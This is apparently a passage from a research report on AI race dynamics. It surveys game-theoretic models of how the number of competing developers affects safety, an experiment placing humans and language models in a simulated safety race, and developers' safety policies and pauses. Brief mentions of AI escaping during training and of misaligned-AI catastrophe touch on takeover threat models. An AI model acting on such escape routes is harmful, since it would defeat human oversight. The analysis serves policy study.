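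Distillation is harder to prevent because it can look like ordinary use. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. Leading developers now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect suspicious requests. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. This result and Anthropic's reported success against distillers are encouraging, but the companies reported both themselves.

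The defences have gaps. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude. It also describes research showing that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its coding skills less than its other skills, because customers can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. This weakness is serious if the main worry is AI that speeds up AI research, because most of that research is software work.

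The defences may also cost Anthropic about 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. Broad restrictions could hurt legitimate users too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think-tank, notes that developers often distil their own models to make smaller ones, and that OpenAI sells tools for customers to do something similar.

In the long run, stopping distillation could help Chinese developers become more original. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought copying those companies could keep closing the gap with them but would make it hard to overtake them. According to another report, he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

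Anyone who wants the leaders to slow down faces a trade-off. Cutting off distillation should lengthen their lead, but the lead would then shrink faster during a slowdown, because followers that no longer rely on the leaders will lose less when the leaders stop.

### What is a lead worth?

A developer with a long lead can spend months on testing and alignment and still be the first to reach a dangerous level of capability, which is valuable if the next developer would be less careful. Amodei adds that a leading company has more power to move others towards its safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

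Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. He also thinks democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries. The average American lead over China is about seven months, or nine if one accepts ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models. Even a slowdown that used up the whole lead would therefore last less than a year, unless the lead grew or China slowed down too.

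Some people therefore want to protect the lead. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks put it at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". Anthropic has warned that if China overtook the United States, authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI and could use the best models for repression. A lead may also be more useful later, when models are more dangerous and better at helping with safety research.

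But a lead provides no time for safety work if nobody is ever willing to give up part of it. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down comfortably, and none had a clear answer. She suspects that fear of losing to China will always make the current lead seem too small. Amodei has a reason not to wait much longer. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from such weak models, but that current models are very useful to study.

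Others think the United States can be more careful without losing its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years, and argues that safety rules would shorten that lead too little to matter. That estimate is higher than the Institute for Progress's, and the argument is much stronger for testing requirements than for a stop lasting many months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests.

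A single company can slow down for less time before losing its lead, because its closest rivals may be only weeks behind. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, supports a global pause but opposes urging careful companies to stop alone. He fears that doing so would leave the world worse prepared if no global pause followed. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, arguing that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

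Lifland doubts that even the whole American lead would be enough, because he thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. This plan uses up some of the lead to make a deal more likely. If talks failed after six months and Chinese developers had kept up their old pace, a seven-month lead would have shrunk to one month.

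## What do models of AI races say about the number of competitors?

Several researchers have built mathematical models of AI races to work out how much competition from close rivals reduces safety work. In most of these models, danger grows with the number of competitors (N), but in some versions it falls because of assumptions that are easy to miss. Nearly every competitor in these models has a real chance of winning, so N is closest to the count at a lag of 90 days, which was at least four in December 2026.

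The researchers all look for an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no competitor could gain by changing only its own.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

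A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, the weakest team can match the strongest by dropping all precautions, but if µ is 6, doing so closes only a sixth of the gap between them.

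Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's skill, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, however many rivals it has. At safety level s, winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n. These two effects balance at s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and its safety cuts can cause a disaster only if it does.

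If all the teams know everyone's skill, the most skilled one always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. It can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e (capped at 1) before the second team would want to cut its own safety to overtake it. The lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. It averages µ/(n + 1), so when µ is below e the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). This version supports the argument that a lead allows the leading team to be safer. It also implies that removing the fifth-place team doesn't change the risk once everyone's skill is settled.

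In the remaining case, each team knows only its own skill. A team with skill x then chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to 1, so weak teams take the most risks. The overall risk is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise. An extra team makes teams of any given skill less careful, but it also makes the winner likely to be more skilled, and more skilled teams are more careful. If skill matters enough, the extra team lowers the risk.

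The table applies these formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | Importance of skill (µ) | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 3 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Their own skill | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's skill | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own skill | 6 | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's skill | 6 | 8% | 12% | 19% |

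Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the real situation. Developers now have benchmarks that show roughly where they all stand, so the rows in which teams know everyone's skill probably fit better. In those rows, the risk always rises with the number of teams. But developers also keep their best models private for months, so they have incomplete knowledge of each other.

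The model assumes that only the first powerful AI affects the outcome, so a careless team that loses does no harm. If the runner-up could also cause a disaster, having many developers would be riskier than the formulas imply.

Reducing the number of teams may not be the best way to make this race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a commitment by every team to donate part of its winnings to good causes. This makes losing less bad for a team, which has the same effect on behaviour as lower enmity. Suppose three teams know everyone's skill, and µ and e are both 1. If they pledge half the prize and consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the risk falls from 75% to 61%. Removing one team instead would lower the risk only to 67%.

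### Sharing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a developer's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the chance that AGI ends in "doom", an existential catastrophe that hurts every developer.

In a model where developers share a fixed total of resources, each spends a larger proportion on speed when there are more of them. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. The assumption of a fixed total fits a merger in which two developers pool their chips, or a market in which chips are scarce. It fits less well when a new developer brings money that would not otherwise have gone into AI.

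The model has a critical market size, above which developers keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, doom costs each developer 100, and the chance of doom is 20%. Each of N equal developers can then expect 80/N − 20, which is a gain of 20 with two developers, zero with four, and a loss of 4 with five. Each of the five still races, because it would expect to lose 20 if it dropped out and the others carried on. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a developer whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

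*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about when developers would launch AGI. Because the catastrophe would hurt all of them, its size cancels out of the calculation, so even a much worse one would not make anyone wait.

Giving every developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes doom less likely only in races below the critical size. In larger races, it makes doom more likely. One explanation is that a developer doing more safety work has to stay in the race for longer. If it expects the race to turn out well, extra resources make staying in more attractive by bringing the reward sooner, so it can be more careful. If it expects the race to turn out badly, extra resources bring the loss closer, so it becomes more eager to win before a rival does.

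A limit on computing power could therefore backfire when there are few developers. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and new capabilities. It is hard to know whether the real industry is above or below the critical size. In the example, lowering the assumed chance of doom from 20% to 10% moves the critical size from four developers to nine. So two people who accept the model could disagree about whether today's industry is too crowded, just because one thinks doom is more likely.

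Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a cautious public AI project or credible commitments to go slowly could improve matters in some circumstances. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that developers may support rules for the whole industry because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This is a self-interested motive for the leading companies' lobbying other than keeping rivals out, though a company could have both.

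### Could two rivals be worse than ten?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model in which extra competitors make everyone more careful. Each player decides how loosely to restrict a powerful technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but if any player goes past an unknown danger point, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

In this model, a player that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up strength without making anyone safer. All players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win. The danger would be fairly low with one player and much higher with two, but it falls as more join. This is because a little extra strength is less likely to decide who wins when there are many rivals, while dying is just as bad for a player however many others die too.

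In Polborn's numerical example, the probability of catastrophe is 1/(1 + [N²/(N − 1)] × [(1 + v/N)/(αv)]). Here N is the number of players, v is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly the contest favours the strongest player. If v is 0.1 and α is 30, the probability falls from 42% with two players to 32% with five and 21% with ten.

The result holds only if the players value winning no more than avoiding catastrophe and settle on the safest equilibrium. Everyone being as reckless as possible is also always an equilibrium. A new player helps only if it is no keener to win than the existing players, because the keenest player sets the level of recklessness for everyone. A rule that drives out one unusually reckless developer could therefore do more good than a rule that drives out three careful ones.

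### What is a month of delay worth?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models N developers during a takeoff, the period between the arrival of AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

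The hazard rises with how capable AI models are and how quickly they improve, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. A month's delay gives researchers longer to learn but also means another month of living with dangerous models. The net benefit of that delay, V, is the reduction in total hazard from arriving one month later. The race model depends heavily on V being positive. If safety researchers learned nothing over time, V would be negative because delay would only add danger.

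A developer slows down only if V is above a certain hurdle, which Gan derives by comparing what a month of delay gains and costs one developer:

1. The developer's models carry 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its own delay lowers that hazard by only V/N.
2. It receives its payoff a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
3. It also becomes less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. This costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

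The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, so the hurdle for V is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3%, which means a developer will wait another month only if that lowers total hazard by at least about 0.083. Under a common rule that slows all developers equally, no developer loses ground, and the developers take the whole reduction in hazard into account. The hurdle then falls to r, or 0.25%.

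An extra developer raises the hurdle because each developer takes a smaller share of the hazard into account and has one more rival to take the prize from. As N grows, π falls because the same prize is a smaller part of a larger industry, but it falls too little to reverse the rise in the hurdle.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
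|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These probabilities are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their compute on capabilities. If the starting figure is 25% instead, a common rule still lowers the risk a lot, to 3.8%, but the drop is only 21 percentage points. With a starting figure of 75%, halving κ lowers the three developers' risk to 49%, slightly more than removing one of them would. The value of a head start can therefore matter as much as the number of developers.

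The figures for four developers are especially doubtful. The developers put 95% of their compute into capabilities and 5% into safety, which leaves none for customers. Gan leaves revenue from customers during the takeoff out of the payoffs, so serving no customers doesn't lower a developer's payoff in the model. Real developers need that revenue to pay for their chips, which should limit how hard they race.

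### When each developer adds its own danger

The main table also assumes that adding a developer leaves the industry's total hazard unchanged if everyone keeps the same pace, so going from three developers to four reduces each one's hazard from a third of the total to a quarter. This isolates the effect on incentives, but it leaves out the possibility that a fourth developer adds to the total because there is one more place where something can go wrong.

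Gan therefore also tried holding the hazard per developer constant. If every developer kept spending half its compute on capabilities, the probability of catastrophe would be, by simple arithmetic, 60% with two developers, 75% with three and 84% with four.

But their incentives change too. Each developer now counts the same fraction of its own hazard however many rivals it has, so the hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π. It is 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Beyond three, each developer races slightly less hard, because the prize is a smaller part of what it stands to lose. The total risk still rises with every added developer up to five, the most that Gan tested, because the growing number of hazardous projects outweighs the slightly slower race. In the main table, risk rises with the number of developers because they race harder.

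### Audits, restraint and open research

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, it doesn't slow the race because each developer still gains as much from going faster.

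Audits could still lower risk by making developers do more safety research. If all three developers raised it from 5% of their compute to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would not fall further because each month of delay would prevent less harm, so the developers would raise capabilities research from 50% of their compute to 75%. If they put the same 25% into safety research under a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

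Raising the productivity of safety research has a similar problem. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%, but developers would speed up and raise it to 66%. Gan does not model what auditors find, so these figures could understate the benefit of an audit that persuaded a developer to hold back a dangerous model.

One developer's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers cuts its capabilities research to 0.06% of compute, the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. If only one developer makes a milder cut, to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

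The number of developers also affects whether rivals slow down when one developer does. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing too if the ratio of the prize to the rest of a developer's value is above N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers. That threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four. At the ratio of 3 used in Gan's main example, a slight slowdown by one developer therefore makes its rival slow down if there are two developers, but makes its rivals speed up if there are four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, and expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. Neither model settles how Anthropic's rivals will respond to its delay. Separate models of voluntary slowing treat the question in more detail.

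In Gan's model, complete openness works as well as a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead of the others. Each developer's research would also speed up everyone's models, so the developer would have to take all the added danger into account. Developers would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

Real open-weight releases are very different from the openness in Gan's model. Developers usually publish months after making a discovery and keep some research private, which restores the advantage of being ahead. The model also leaves out the fact that published findings reach foreign rivals. Its catastrophe is misaligned AI, so it does not count the help that openness could give to someone planning a biological attack.

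### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two developers that have already built their systems and must decide when to release them. Each system is unsafe with some probability, and the two risks may be correlated. A developer can release immediately, or spend one period testing and then decide. A safe system earns 1 per period if it is the only one on the market. A developer that releases an unsafe system pays L in liability and then withdraws it. If both developers are on the market, they share the gains and losses, but a developer that released a safe system first keeps more than half the market when the other follows.

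Suppose each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, L is 5, and testing catches every fault. Releasing immediately loses 0.2 on average (0.8 in expected profit minus 1.0 in expected liability), so the two developers would earn more together by waiting. But the expected gain from being first is the extra market share multiplied by the chance that both systems are safe, which is 72% with a correlation of 0.5.

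If the first developer would keep 80% of the market, its reward is 0.3 × 0.72, or 0.216. This is more than the loss of 0.2, so both release immediately, whatever they expect the other to do. If it would keep only 60%, the reward is 0.072 and both wait. At 70%, the reward is 0.144, and each releases early only if it expects the other to, because two developers releasing together lose only 0.1 each. Choi and colleagues call this last case a race driven by "fear of missing out". The developers might avoid it if each were sure the other would wait.

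Correlated risks make an early race more likely. If the two risks were unrelated, the chance that both systems were safe would be 64%, and even an 80% market share would be worth only 0.192. Neither developer would then release early unless it expected the other to. Developers that use similar methods are more likely to share a hidden flaw, so they also have more reason to rush.

Correlation can have the opposite effect when testing is poor, because a rival's release shows whether one's own system is safe. Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, tests catch only half of unsafe systems, and the first developer keeps 60% of the market. If one developer releases, the other earns 0.30 by releasing too, but 0.32 by waiting to see what happens. In some cases both wait for the other, even though they would earn more together by releasing. Waiting is still usually better for society if a catastrophe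 would do great harm to the public.

Choi and colleagues suggest holding developers liable for more of the harm, reducing the advantage of being first, and making systems less alike. They think direct rules such as the EU AI Act may be justified because governments may not be able to do much about the last two.

The model has only two developers, so it shows the effect of having a rival but not what happens as N grows. It also assumes that a developer can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. That assumption fits poorly with open-weight models and with any catastrophe that is irreversible the first time it happens.

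### When one mistake is enough

The number of developers can matter even if none of them is selfish or in a hurry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers N agents who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take an action that affects everyone, such as releasing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the action's value with some error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

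In one of their examples, the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so each agent has about a 16% chance of acting. The chance that at least one acts is then about 50% with four agents and 87% with twelve. They call this the unilateralist's curse. Their real example is Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought a few would do little harm and released them in 1859. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

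The curse depends on a larger group than racing does. A developer a year behind the leader puts little pressure on the leader, but next year it may be able to release a model as dangerous as the leader's is now. So the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list may be a better estimate of this group than the four within 90 days of the frontier. If a model has open weights, the group also includes everyone who can download and misuse it.

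The formula assumes that the agents make mistakes independently. Developers that rely on the same safety tests will often make the same mistake, so extra developers add less risk than the formula implies. But twelve developers with different tests could still be safer than twelve with the same test if a regulator allowed a release only when most of the tests found no serious danger.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share information, demand stronger evidence before acting when many others could also act, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. A government with a veto over releases would be one such institution. One objection is that some people who defied their peers did a lot of good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

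The same mathematics works against safety when every developer must agree to a pause. If there are twelve developers and each has a 16% chance of wrongly refusing, there is an 87% chance that at least one will block the pause. A binding rule avoids this problem because it doesn't need unanimous consent.

### What makes risk rise with N?

The models differ mainly in how much of the danger from its own carelessness a developer takes into account. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's shortcuts matter only if it wins, so each team has less reason to be careful when there are more teams. In Polborn's model, a reckless player can kill itself and everyone else whether or not it was going to win, so extra rivals don't reduce the danger it faces from its own recklessness. Which model fits better probably depends on the type of catastrophe. If AI escapes during a training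 run, its developer's position in the race hardly matters.

| Model | What happens as N grows | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Risk usually rises, but can fall if teams know only their own skill | Only the winner's safety matters |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Risk rises | Developers share a fixed pool of resources |
| Polborn | Risk is highest with two and then falls | The most reckless player sets the danger for everyone |
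| Gan, fixed industry hazard | Risk rises, then levels off | Each developer counts only its share of the hazard |
| Gan, fixed hazard per developer | Risk rises in the cases tested | Each developer adds a separate danger |
| Bostrom and colleagues | Risk rises | One mistaken developer is enough, and mistakes are independent |

The results of most racing models also depend on a large reward for being first. If customers can easily switch to a slightly later AI system, developers lose little by taking more care. Gan's three developers would face a risk of 12% instead of 75% if there were no contest for the prize. No single company has come to dominate the real market, which suggests that commercial leads have not been very decisive so far. But developers may still race hard if they expect the first to automate AI research to gain a permanent lead.

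Most of these researchers also assume that competitors are alike or differ only by chance. But real rules don't remove developers at random. A costly audit might remove a careful start-up and leave a careless large company. N would then fall, but each remaining developer might still be as dangerous as before. In Polborn's model, this would increase the risk if more than one developer remained.

In the racing models, adding the first rival usually has the biggest effect. In Gan's main version, a single developer would choose the same pace as under a common rule, with a 6% risk. A second developer adds 47 percentage points, a third adds 22 and a fourth adds 6. A fifth adds nothing, but only because the developers have already reached the limit on capabilities research. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a similar pattern when teams know everyone's skill and µ and e are both 1, with the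 risk rising from 67% for two teams to 75% for three and 80% for four. Reducing the number of developers from five to four may therefore do little to slow a race, and in Polborn's model it makes the remaining developers more reckless.

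## Do competitors cut back on safety in practice?

Competition can affect safety through how close the nearest rival is or how many rivals there are. A developer with one rival two weeks behind is under pressure, and so is a developer with five rivals six months behind, but removing two of those five would not ease the pressure on the first developer. There is some evidence about how people and companies respond to a close or careless rival, but much less about how their behaviour changes as rivals are added.

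### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people up online and had each one run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

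A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose all their points. The risk was highest for a winner who had always been unsafe, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment, and half as high for one who had been unsafe half the time. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who were always safe would get 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

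Players often chose unsafe development even at 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that players would choose safe development more often at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% treatment later.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The strongest was that players copied each other. Among players who had just chosen safely and were level with their rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely. Position also seemed to matter. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks.

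The effect of falling behind gave the paper its title, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The effect was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions failed, so the patterns are more likely to be flukes. A player's position also depends on their own earlier choices, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show the effect of adding a second, or even whether people with one rival are less careful than people with none.

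### Language models in a bigger race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models in the same race. Over the first five rounds with two companies, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People were unsafe 56% of the time.

The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using two small OpenAI models that each played against copies of themselves.

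| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. The two-company races were not a matched comparison, so GPT-5.4-nano's rate of only 54% in them does not establish that a third company makes a big difference.

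Pham and colleagues warn that they cannot isolate the effect of group size, partly because adding companies also changed the payoffs. By their formula, if every company is safe, each earns 1 point per round in a race of two, a third of a point in a race of three and nothing in a race of four, and loses 0.2 points in a race of five. A model might therefore have become less safe because safety earned fewer points, rather than because it had more rivals. Extra rivals may also reduce profits in a real market, but an experiment has to separate the two effects to show which one matters.

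The results on position were also mixed. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, but GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in both positions. The wording of the instructions mattered far more than position or group size. Describing a company's executive as risk-loving instead of cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by at least 50 percentage points in every model tested this way.

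It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. So these results are weak evidence of how real companies would respond to more rivals.

### Testing time

Bengio and colleagues note that a company may lose market share to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for more testing.

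Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has cut its testing time. The Decoder mentions reports that the company has greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers were getting days instead of the months they once had, and linked this to pressure to release new models quickly.

OpenAI now automates many of its tests, so a shorter review may be just as good. But automation would need to have improved a lot to make up for such a large cut, and newer models can do more things that need testing. The reports fit the theory that competition makes developers less careful, but they don't show whether OpenAI was responding to one close rival or several.

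### What the companies' own policies allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both have voluntary policies for managing catastrophic risk, and both policies take account of what competitors do.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released in April 2025, added a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, though in August it said that the framework would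 change.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, under the original 2023 version the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

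Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its promises.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no company could meet some of the highest security standards alone. But the policy's introduction centres on competition. In it, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, so it was loosening its promise in anticipation.

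Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is about to, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
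- If all the competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their protections.

The first promise depends on how close the nearest rival is, while the second depends on the number of rivals, because one competitor that misses the standard is enough to cancel it. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them do is 51% with three competitors and 21% with seven. Similarly, a single reckless release by anyone could trigger OpenAI's clause.

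These texts link safety to the number of developers near the frontier more directly than anything else developers have published, but they only describe what a company might do. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where neither promise applies, and it could find reasons not to pause where one does.

### When developers have held back

Both companies have since shown more restraint than a simple race model would predict. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. One example of a critical ability, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

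Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

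*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety. Forlini adds that the company's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing at the critical threshold. This counts in favour of voluntary frameworks, because OpenAI kept an expensive promise while at least three rivals were close to it. But its models had just hacked another company, and a developer may be much less willing to pause before anything has gone wrong.

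Anthropic also restricted a release in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use in June, with extra safeguards.

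Anthropic was probably freer to hold Mythos back because nobody else had a model like it to sell. This fits the human experiment, in which players who were ahead took fewer risks. But these few cases are weak evidence, because they all come from two leading companies and outsiders rarely learn about delays that developers considered and rejected.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also make developers safer. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals copy it because they want the same staff, customers and press coverage. For example, when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

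He accepts that commercial pressure to lower standards is very real. His view that the leading company can do the most to raise them is convenient for Anthropic.

The best evidence for his argument is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published or updated one, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic says some companies have also adopted filters against bioweapons requests similar to the ones it introduced in May 2025.

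The timing suggests that rivals copied Anthropic, but governments were also encouraging companies to write frameworks of this kind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and some might have done so without Anthropic's example. There is little evidence yet about how well the frameworks work. Publishing a document also costs much less than delaying a model, so rivals that copy this practice may still ignore more expensive ones.

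If Amodei is right, having at least one rival is useful, because a single developer has nobody to learn from or lose staff to. The benefit of a sixth developer is less clear, because it might invent a new safety practice or might skip existing ones to attract customers.

### Evidence from banking

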